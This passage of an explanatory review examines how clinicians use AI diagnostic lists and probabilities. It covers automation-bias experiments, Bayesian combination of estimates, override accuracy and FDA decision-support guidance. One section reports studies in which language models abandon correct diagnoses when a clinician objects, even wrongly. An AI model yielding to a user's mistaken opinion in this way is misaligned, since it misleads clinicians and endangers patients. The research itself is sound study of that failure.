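In one of the two studies, *SPICED-ACS* (2019), Knoery, Bond and colleagues asked 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff to decide whether each of 36 ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, showed a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A third of the ECGs did, a third were normal and a third were borderline. Most came with a percentage that the researchers had made up but presented as the computer's certainty of a heart attack. The rest had no percentage and served as the control.

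| Displayed certainty of a heart attack | Readings | Odds of a correct reading, compared with no figure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 727 | – | 79% |
| Low (0–20%) | 815 | 1.15 (0.90 to 1.48) | 81% |
| Medium (30–60%) | 906 | 0.79 (0.63 to 1.00) | 75% |
| High (80–100%) | 814 | 0.49 (0.39 to 0.62) | 65% |

The last column is derived from the study's counts and odds ratios. Only the fall at high certainty was statistically significant. Knoery and colleagues also report that showing any figure improved accuracy overall, with an odds ratio of 1.06, and Jackson and colleagues repeat this finding. But by the study's own counts, participants were correct less often with a figure (1,868 of 2,535 readings, or 73.7%) than without one (574 of 727, or 79.0%). The reported overall benefit is therefore not evidence for showing a figure.

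The fall at high certainty looks like automation bias, as Knoery and colleagues suggest. But if participants had simply deferred to the figures, they should have done clearly better when the figure was right than when it was wrong. The odds ratio for that comparison was only 1.03 and not significant, although the comparison left out some of the borderline ECGs. The number of readings in each row is also consistent with every participant seeing high figures on the same nine ECGs. If so, those nine may just have been harder to read.

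The other study, published in 2024, had 220 US physicians read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. All the advice came with a confidence level chosen at random between 65% and 94%, so the study could not test advice without a number or wrong advice with a low one. The confidence level had no clear effect on how sure physicians felt or how useful they found the advice. It did seem to affect which explanations helped. When the advice was right, boxes drawn around the important part of the X-ray helped radiologists more than a comparison with a typical image did, but only at the lower confidence levels. For other physicians, the boxes had this advantage only at the higher levels. The researchers also drew more precise boxes when the confidence was high, so the percentage was not the only thing that changed.

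### Experiments since the review

Several later experiments have part of the necessary design. Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, studied 11 healthcare professionals who diagnosed ultrasound images of the liver and bile ducts. Their tool, BiTNet, showed a suggestion, its top three diagnoses and a confidence level. Users had more than twice the odds of following the AI when its confidence was high. But the tool generated the confidence levels, and the researchers did not vary them at random. An AI's confidence is likely to be higher for clear images, and doctors are more likely to reach the same diagnosis unaided when the image is clear.

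*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) compares the same kind of AI output with and without a display of uncertainty. Nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans. With the uncertainty display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither result shows that the physicians judged the outlines better. The display should raise trust in good outlines and lower it in bad ones, and average trust doesn't show whether it did. Judging an outline is also a different task from choosing a diagnosis.

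In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that marks passages in a child's records that may describe signs of autism, then suggests whether the child meets the criteria. They deliberately included correct and incorrect suggestions. The 21 clinicians were confident both when the suggestion was right and when it was wrong, and those still in training misjudged every case the tool got wrong. The software calculates a probability for each passage it marks but doesn't display it. Showing these probabilities to half of the clinicians would have tested whether seeing them helps people notice the tool's mistakes.

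### Combining an AI's 70% with a doctor's 60%

Even a well-calibrated number is useful only if the doctor knows what to do with it. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that her patient has an embolism, and the AI puts it at 70%. A natural reaction is to settle somewhere in between, but Bayes' rule can give a result well outside that range:

combined odds = doctor's odds × AI's odds / shared odds

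The shared odds are the odds of an embolism given only what the doctor and the AI both know. The formula assumes that, beyond this shared knowledge, the doctor's evidence is independent of the AI's, both among patients with an embolism and among those without one. The doctor's 60% is odds of 1.5 and the AI's 70% is odds of 2.33, and multiplying them gives 3.5.

| What the doctor and the AI both know | Probability on that basis alone | Combined probability |
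|---|---|---|
| Nothing that favors either answer | 50% | 78% |
| Embolism is uncommon in such patients | 20% | 93% |
| Embolism is very common in such patients | 80% | 47% |
| The history, which is all the doctor has | 60% | 70% |

In the first row, the doctor and the AI have separate reasons to suspect an embolism, so together they should be more confident than either is alone. In the second, both have found evidence that greatly raised a low starting probability. In the third, both have found evidence against an embolism, even though their estimates are above 50%. A doctor needs to know the starting probability, as well as the two final numbers, to tell these situations apart.

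In the last row, the AI has all the doctor's information plus one more finding. Her 60% therefore adds nothing, and the combined estimate should be the AI's 70%. Starting from even odds and multiplying by the odds from each estimate would give 78%, but that counts the history twice, much as simple Bayes counts related findings twice.

If the doctor and the AI have read the same record, the formula does not apply. Two perfect reasoners with the same evidence and starting point would reach the same probability, so the gap between her 60% and the AI's 70% reflects a disagreement about what the record means. If she has no reason to trust one estimate more than the other, about 65% is sensible. If she knows that the AI's probabilities are well calibrated for patients like hers and that her own tend to be too low, she should move closer to 70%.

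Real cases usually fall between these extremes. The doctor and the AI both have the notes and test results, but the doctor has also examined the patient. It's easier for her to start from the AI's number and adjust only for findings the AI didn't have. If she finds a sign that is half as common in patients with an embolism as in those without one, she halves the AI's odds from 2.33 to 1.17, which is a probability of 54%. This works only if the tool shows which findings it used, and if the new finding doesn't largely repeat one of them.

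### How radiologists combined the numbers

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how far professionals depart from this arithmetic. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's probability for each one. Some readings also included the patient's history, which the AI never saw. The main results cover two broad abnormalities: cloudy areas in the lungs, and problems with the heart or the center of the chest. Five experienced chest radiologists set the reference answers.

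The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make the estimates more accurate on average. Showing the radiologists the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%. Unfamiliarity with the AI is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, because the radiologists had read about its performance and seen its output for 50 example patients. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

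The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when they saw that the AI put the probability of an abnormality below 20%, but less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The AI also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

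log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

A radiologist following Bayes' rule would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own, with the AI's likelihood ratio covering only what the AI adds to their own reading. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence and 0.88 to their own. At a weight of 0.26, AI evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 1.8. In the same model, radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

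Giving the AI too little weight would lose some of the benefit, but a radiologist's estimate would still move in the right direction. It can move in the wrong direction if she ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own. Suppose an abnormality is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and the AI then gives 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, it looks like further evidence for the abnormality, and with a weight of 0.26 it raises her estimate to 59%. But the AI's probability is based on the same shadow. If the AI normally gives shadows like this one 60%, its 30% is a reason to lower her estimate. In the experiment, AI probabilities between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when they should have lowered them according to the Bayesian calculation.

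The two mistakes can also partly cancel each other out. If the prior probability is 50%, the doctor's estimate is 60% and the AI's is 70%, the fitted weights give 64%. That is too low if the doctor and the AI have independent evidence, but close to the sensible answer if they have read the same record.

These weights are averages, and radiologists varied widely. About 48% did better with the AI. The system was an image classifier from 2019 that gave a separate probability for each abnormality, so doctors might respond differently to a ranked list from a language model. As in the skin experiment, no group saw the AI's conclusions without the numbers.

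### The case for and against numbers

The best argument for showing probabilities is that a ranking alone doesn't show how uncertain the diagnoses are. If the top diagnosis has a low probability, the doctor has a reason to keep looking, and if a diagnosis she was worried about has a very low one, she may be able to drop it. The radiology results support the second use, since low probabilities made radiologists more accurate. Probabilities also let a doctor combine the AI's evidence with her own by calculation, which she can't do with only a ranking.

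The results for middling probabilities are a serious problem for the first use. A radiologist who sees 40% should rely mainly on her own reading, yet radiologists who saw such numbers did worse than they had without them. So it isn't safe to assume doctors will treat a middling probability as a warning. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how radiologists behaved, it would be better to leave most cases to either the AI or the radiologist alone than to show radiologists the AI's probabilities. A less drastic option would be to show the probability only in the range where tests have found it helps.

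Clinicians might plausibly defer too much to high probabilities, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the ECG study, accuracy was lower when high probabilities were shown, but the ECGs themselves may explain this. BiTNet users followed confident advice more often, which is appropriate if confident advice is more often right. In the radiology experiment, the average participant gave the AI too little weight. High probabilities could still do harm if a tool is badly calibrated, and several of the language models described earlier gave wrong diagnoses a probability of 90% or more.

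False precision is easier to demonstrate. If a tool has given 100 past patients a probability of 60%, and 60 of them had the disease, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Estimating it to within half a percentage point would take about 37,000 such patients. A change from 61% to 63% on the display therefore suggests a distinction that hardly any hospital could check. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points would lose little information, and clinicians could still use the rounded numbers in the formula above, which they couldn't do with words such as "likely".

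Researchers could test the effect of the probabilities with existing technology by repeating the Dokkyo trial and adding a group that sees the same list with probabilities. But the new trial would have to be much larger. Detecting a fall in doctors' accuracy from 35% to 30% when the AI is wrong would take about 1,400 answers to such cases in each group, compared with 88 in the Dokkyo trial.

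## Whether clinicians override wrong lists, and with what result

Because a doctor can overrule a right diagnosis as well as a wrong one, the number of overrides doesn't show whether they help patients.

### Counting corrected and spoiled diagnoses

Suppose an AI's first diagnosis is right for 800 of 1,000 patients. Two doctors each override it 150 times, with these invented results:

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
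|---|---|---|
| Overrides of a wrong diagnosis | 110 | 50 |
| Wrong diagnoses replaced with the right one | 80 | 35 |
| Overrides of a right diagnosis | 40 | 100 |
| Patients with the right diagnosis in the end | 840 | 735 |

Doctor A and Doctor B both have an override rate of 15%, but Doctor A's overrides add 40 correct diagnoses, while Doctor B's lose 65. Some overrides neither add nor lose a correct diagnosis, because the doctor replaces one wrong diagnosis with another.

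Overrides raise accuracy above that of the AI alone if:

(1 − p) × c > p × s

Overriding the AI improves accuracy only if the doctor corrects more wrong diagnoses than she makes right ones wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the share of its wrong diagnoses that she corrects has to be more than four times the share of its right diagnoses that she makes wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, it has to be more than nine times as large. A doctor who corrects 40% of the AI's errors therefore has to make fewer than 10% of its right diagnoses wrong when the AI is 80% accurate, and fewer than about 4% when it is 90% accurate. As the tools improve, doctors have to be more selective about when they override them.

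Many people who check AI's work don't seem to be selective enough about when to override it. Medical Economics reports that where AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check its work significantly lowered performance. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone.

This count weights all errors equally, even though wrongly removing pulmonary embolism from a list can do far more harm than wrongly adding it.

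### Wrong advice that clinicians followed

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each case described a patient with sudden respiratory failure and included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term lung damage).

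The clinicians diagnosed two cases alone and six with an AI's scores for three diseases. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model that produced the scores. One such model gave patients aged 80 or older a high score for pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation of the score, with colors on the X-ray marking the areas that most influenced it.

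| What clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | Up 2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | Up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | Down 11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | Down 9.1 points |

The biased model's explanations could, in principle, have shown clinicians that it was biased. In one example, the colors marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. The 2.3-point difference between scores with and without explanations from the biased model could easily be due to chance.

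Without explanations, biased scores lowered accuracy about four times as much as standard scores raised it. If those averages held in a hospital, showing the scores would lower overall accuracy once the model went wrong in this way for more than about 20% of patients, or about 33% with explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial predicting that time pressure would make such errors worse.

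Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these figures can't be applied directly to a real product.

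Physicians trained in the use of AI were also misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

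Physicians who received only unaltered recommendations chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18 percentage points. If the whole effect came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, accuracy in those cases fell by about 37 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed recommendations was probably larger.

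The researchers attribute the drop to automation bias, but the trial's design can't establish how much of the drop that explains. The comparison group had good advice for all six cases, so a physician who spotted every inserted error and diagnosed those three patients unaided would still tend to score lower than colleagues in that group. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the drop came from receiving bad advice and how much from losing good advice.

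The format of the advice also affects whether doctors override it. In the radiology experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a differential diagnosis made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while step-by-step reasoning led them to rely on the model more appropriately. This is discouraging for list displays, because a list of several diagnoses might be expected to make doctors doubt the first one.

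### Learning from patients' outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn to override a faulty tool by seeing how their patients fare, using a treatment decision instead of a diagnosis. In their first experiment, 105 doctors each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient, then learned whether that patient had recovered.

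The classification was meaningless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. But doctors treated 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the patients labeled highly sensitive and 51 for the others, when the correct rating for both was 50.

The doctors' decisions helped to hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. A doctor who compared the two groups without allowing for treatment would conclude that the AI was right. The same effect could hide a diagnostic tool's errors, because doctors order fewer tests for a disease that the tool gives a low probability, and so find fewer cases of it.

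This can't be the whole explanation, because the groups also differed in a second experiment, with 118 doctors, in which the drug was useless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the right answer was zero. The labels caused the difference between the groups, but the AI didn't necessarily cause the belief that the drug worked at all, since people often make that mistake when most patients recover anyway.

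Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable at first. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how the AI worked, and their training encourages them to follow established classifications. With a real patient, they would have had a history, test results and their own knowledge to compare with the AI's labels. But in the study they had 60 outcomes to learn from, which is more feedback than a hospital doctor often gets about a diagnosis.

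### Doctors who kept their own answers

Other doctors have the opposite problem. In 2023, Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin growths (*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2025). The dermatologists rated each growth on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw an AI's rating, and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and made it give wrong answers on five randomly chosen images.

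The study reports every combination of the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, so it allows a full account of who corrected whom:

| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |

When the AI was wrong and the doctors had been right, they kept their answer 86% of the time. When the AI was right and the doctors had been wrong, they failed to correct their answer 90% of the time. Most of these doctors resisted bad advice because they resisted nearly all advice, so the 86% figure is not evidence of good judgment.

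The doctors ended with 54 more right answers than they started with, a gain of 1 percentage point. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, they would have had another 761. Their final answers corrected 490 of the AI's errors (c = 44%) and spoiled 1,251 of its right answers (s = 30%). To match the AI alone, they needed c to be almost four times s, but it was about 1.5 times s.

The scoring makes the doctors look somewhat more stubborn than they were. Küper and colleagues counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some "wrong" answers only expressed doubt. A doctor could also move towards the AI's answer without moving far enough for the change to count. The doctors shifted slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. The researchers placed the AI's errors at random, so some fell on easy images, where a real tool would rarely err and a dermatologist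 would easily notice the error.

The display may partly explain the low uptake. In the skin experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, a single probability of malignancy didn't help doctors either, although probabilities for seven diagnoses did. The dermatologists may also have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given, whereas the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had given no earlier answer on the same case.

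Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a larger and newer experiment that also found doctors hard to mislead. The study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, included nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions. When the AI was wrong, its fluent explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, but primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

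Whether clinicians trust AI too much or too little therefore depends on the task and the display as well as on the clinician. A hospital can't assume that its clinicians will always err in the same direction. In ALLIANCE, the trial of the AI tool Prof. Valmed, doctors appeared to rely on the tool too much.

### Edits that made a good list worse

In the experiments so far, researchers chose when the AI would be wrong. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, instead let doctors edit an AI's real output. Their system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's AMIE that interviews patients by text without giving them medical advice. It then drafts a message to the patient and writes a note for a supervising doctor with a differential diagnosis, the reasons for it and a plan. The doctor reviews both, makes any changes and must approve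 the message before the patient receives it.

Patient actors played 60 scenarios. An early-career primary care doctor and either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant also handled each scenario under the same rules. The supervising doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and didn't know who had conducted each interview. Independent physicians then rated both the original and the edited notes.

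Edits to g-AMIE's notes improved diagnostic quality in four scenarios (6.7%), reduced it in 13 (21.7%) and did not change the rating in the other 43. Edits to the human clinicians' notes improved it more often, in 20% of scenarios for the early-career doctors and 17% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Across all groups, the supervising doctors found a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed. But the independent physicians judged that the doctors had not edited g-AMIE's message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios.

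Many edits only shortened g-AMIE's long notes, often by deleting the justification for the differential diagnosis. The next doctor to read the note then has less information for deciding which findings to check.

g-AMIE sometimes got the patient's account wrong, as the human clinicians did, but the supervising doctors consistently corrected these errors. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The doctors' edits also tended to improve the follow-up plans, but they made g-AMIE's choice of tests worse. Doctors may therefore be better at correcting the information behind a list than at reordering the list, though the study wasn't designed to test this.

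The result for diagnoses is weaker than it looks. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four would happen about one time in 20. g-AMIE's diagnoses also started with high ratings, which had more room to fall than to rise. Vedadi and colleagues note that this kind of regression to the mean could explain why edits lowered g-AMIE's ratings and raised the clinicians'. Physicians often disagree about what belongs on a differential, so some of the apparent harm may be a difference of opinion between supervisor and rater.

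The working conditions were also artificial. The supervisors had no training in the task, could not speak to the patient themselves, and didn't know which tests the imaginary clinic could offer. The ratings may not have captured the value of their edits that added safety advice or sent the patient for more urgent care.

### What the tool does when a doctor objects

An override can also change the AI's later output. But a doctor can change a Bayesian program's list only by changing a finding or one of the program's stored probabilities. If she believes that the patient has pneumonia, she can't enter that belief, so it doesn't affect the list.

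A doctor using a language model enters her opinion in the same conversation as the findings. If she types that she thinks the patient has pneumonia, the model may move pneumonia to the top of the list even though no finding has changed. She could mistake this for independent confirmation, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models first diagnosed each case alone. They then received the same case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and proposed next steps, and were told to do their own analysis.

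When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average than when they worked alone, though some of that gain may be copying. When the clinician's list lacked the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. This loss varied widely between models. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without reasoning first, but no more than 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

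Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician disagree with a model after it had chosen a diagnosis. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had been wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model had been right.

| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 94% | 75% | 1.3 |
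| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 4 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 12% | 7% | 1.8 |

The last column is calculated from the other two and works as a likelihood ratio. It shows how strongly the model's switch to a doctor's answer supports that answer. Suppose the doctor and the model disagree, one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be the one. The probability that the doctor is right rises from 50% to only 51% if GPT-4o then switches to her answer, but to about 80% if GPT-5 switches after reasoning.

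A refusal to switch is much less informative. When GPT-5 with reasoning keeps its answer after a doctor objects, the probability that the doctor is right falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the model also rejects most correct objections. This makes it less useful to a doctor who has noticed something it missed. Longer reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to accept both wrong and correct objections, so it doesn't simply make a model better at handling them.

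Of the 21 model versions, 20 gave way more often when the clinician's wrong diagnosis was plausible than when it was implausible. GPT-4o gave way 78.5% of the time even to diagnoses that no expert would have considered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a right diagnosis in 43% of cases when the clinician gave reasons and in 74% when the clinician gave none. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the model may examine reasons critically but treat a bare statement as the judgment of an authority.

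These were scripted arguments about difficult teaching cases, and newer models may respond differently. The practical lesson for a doctor is to keep corrections of fact separate from opinions. If the patient's calf has in fact been swollen for ten years, she can re-run the case in a new conversation with that fact corrected and without her own diagnosis, so that her opinion can't be the cause of any change in the list.

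### Forming a diagnosis first

The simplest remedy for over-reliance is for doctors to reach their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In the *Nature Medicine* study, people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, and Columbia DBMI reports that even physicians showed this effect.

Deferring less to the AI helps only when the AI is wrong, which may be why seeing the AI's analysis before answering worked better in the trial by Everett and colleagues. In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists answered first and then ignored most of the AI's good advice. Whether answering first improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right and how well the doctor can tell when it is wrong.

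Lopez and colleagues recommend the reverse order for models whose answers are easily swayed by the user's opinion. The doctor should get the AI's list before telling it what she thinks, so that her opinion doesn't influence the list. She can follow both pieces of advice by writing down her diagnosis where the model can't read it, asking the model for its list, and then comparing the two. This takes longer, but it keeps the two opinions independent and gives the hospital a record of both.

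If a clinician does share her view with the model, admitting doubt seems to help. Lopez and colleagues tested adding the line "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input. GPT-5 without reasoning had included the right diagnosis in 75.5% of cases, but in only 65.1% when the clinician gave it a misleading list. The added line reversed this drop without reducing the benefit of good advice, but it did little to move the right diagnosis back into first place. Doctors who are wrong but confident would be the least likely to write such a line, so the software would have to add it for them.

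### Asking doctors to judge the list

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested the effect of asking physicians whether the right diagnosis was on an AI's list. Twenty physicians from Dokkyo Medical University read 20 cases, each with an AI's list of ten diagnoses, and gave up to three diagnoses of their own. Half of the physicians also had to answer the question. The right diagnosis was on the list in ten of the 20 cases.

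Physicians who had to judge whether the list was correct diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. The difference could be due to chance, as the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 4. The physicians judged the list correctly 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

When physicians judged the list correctly, their own diagnosis was right in 54.5% of cases, compared with about 21% when they misjudged it, a figure calculated from the study's totals. Knowing the diagnosis helps with both tasks. A physician who recognizes a heart attack can quickly check whether it is on the list, but one who doesn't know the diagnosis has little basis for judging the list, and those are the cases in which she most needs help. The difference therefore doesn't show that better judgment of the list causes better diagnosis.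 With only ten physicians in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

Giving doctors new information about the advice may be a better remedy. In the 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

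This randomized trial, which used a recent model, has the most encouraging result for any remedy here. It also offers some evidence on whether showing numbers helps, although the number was a rating of the advice as a whole rather than a probability for each diagnosis. Physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the general figure, the case rating or the colored light produced the effect.

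The inserted errors may have been easier for the rating models to detect because ChatGPT had not made them itself. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake on a hard case, models trained on similar text may well make the same one, and the light would be green. Half of the cases contained an error, which is probably far more than a doctor would see in practice. With fewer errors, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms, and doctors might stop looking at them. A trial that used ChatGPT's natural errors would address both problems.

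### Recording the reasons for overrides

Hospitals could also ask doctors to record why they depart from a list, but none of these studies tested whether this improves decisions. The g-AMIE study suggests that the reasons alone would be poor evidence that a departure was right, because supervisors gave clinically significant reasons for many edits that independent physicians didn't consider improvements.

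To be useful, a log has to record the AI's diagnosis, the doctor's diagnosis before she saw the AI's, her final diagnosis and what the patient turned out to have. It also has to include the cases in which she accepted the AI's answer, because a log of overrides alone would leave out the AI errors she failed to catch, like those in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

Clinicians' reasons then help to sort the overrides. "The AI used an old finding" points to a fault in the data, which someone can check the same day. If the reason is "The patient has a sign that the AI didn't know about", the doctor would be expected to do better than the AI. "I disagree" gives a reviewer nothing to check, but a hospital could look at whether these overrides are right less often than others.

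It takes time to log enough overrides to tell whether the doctor or the AI is right more often. If the doctor was right in 60 of 100 overrides where exactly one of them was right, the result could still be due to chance. The final diagnosis may also be unreliable, since the doctor who made the override often decides which tests to order and what to write in the record. For a fair count, someone who knows neither the AI's answer nor the doctor's would have to review the outcome.

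## What regulators require for review and override

US and EU regulators both expect clinicians to check an AI's diagnoses and reject wrong ones. In the US, a tool may be exempt from regulation as a medical device if a professional can review the basis for its recommendations. In the EU, most diagnostic software for clinicians counts as a medical device whether or not they can do this, and human oversight is an additional requirement.

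### The US test

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the official guidance now in force, sets out four criteria that the software has to meet:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or a radiologist's written report.
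- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation.

Software that fails any of these criteria is a device, and its maker may need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. In September 2022, the FDA published final, non-binding guidance on how it interprets the criteria, and it revised the guidance in January 2026.

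For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language who the tool is for, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. The tool should also flag missing or unexpected input for each patient. In the 2022 version of its guidance, the FDA asked for a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the recommendations. In the 2026 version, it asks only for the general approach, and advises developers to put the most relevant information first to avoid information overload.

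One example in the guidance shows how a list can fail this criterion. The software reads a woman's medical record and latest mammogram report, then lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, and the decision isn't urgent. The FDA would still treat it as a device, because the doctor can't see what information it took from the record, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendations.

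Showing the most influential variables would help a doctor follow the diagnosis list. But the guidance neither requires nor recommends a record of how a list changed, a way to rerun a case without one finding, or evidence that the stated probabilities are calibrated.

At a March 2026 town hall, an official said that a language model can also meet the fourth criterion if it gives the professional enough information to review (transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). It is hard to decide what counts as the basis for a model's answer, because its written explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer.

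### A list, a single diagnosis and a probability

Under the 2022 guidance, a ranked list of options could meet the third criterion, but a single specific diagnosis could not. The FDA was concerned about automation bias, because it expected users to accept a single answer more readily than one from a list. Officials set no minimum length for the list, and one said in the webinar transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) that it could have a couple of options or many.

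The 2022 guidance also counted "a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" as a specific output, which failed the third criterion. On a literal reading, a tool that gave a list of options, such as "embolism, pneumonia, heart failure", could therefore become a regulated device if its maker added a probability to each one, such as "embolism 40%", and changed nothing else.

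An official said at the webinar that the FDA did not intend to enforce its rules for simple calculations that clinicians routinely use, such as risk scores from clinical guidelines. The official was answering a participant's question about the Wells score, a points system for estimating the risk of pulmonary embolism.

In the 2026 guidance, a specific output still fails the third criterion, but the FDA now says it won't enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance also drops the sentence about risk probabilities, and its examples of software the FDA won't apply its device rules to include a tool that estimates the risk of death after a lung transplant. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) also concludes that the guidance no longer strictly bars risk scores.

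| What the tool shows, if it meets the other criteria | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of options | Not a device | Not a device |
| One specific diagnosis | Device | Device, but no enforcement if it is the only clinically appropriate option |
| Probability of one disease | Device, but no enforcement for some simple calculators | Device, but no enforcement if a single score is clinically appropriate |
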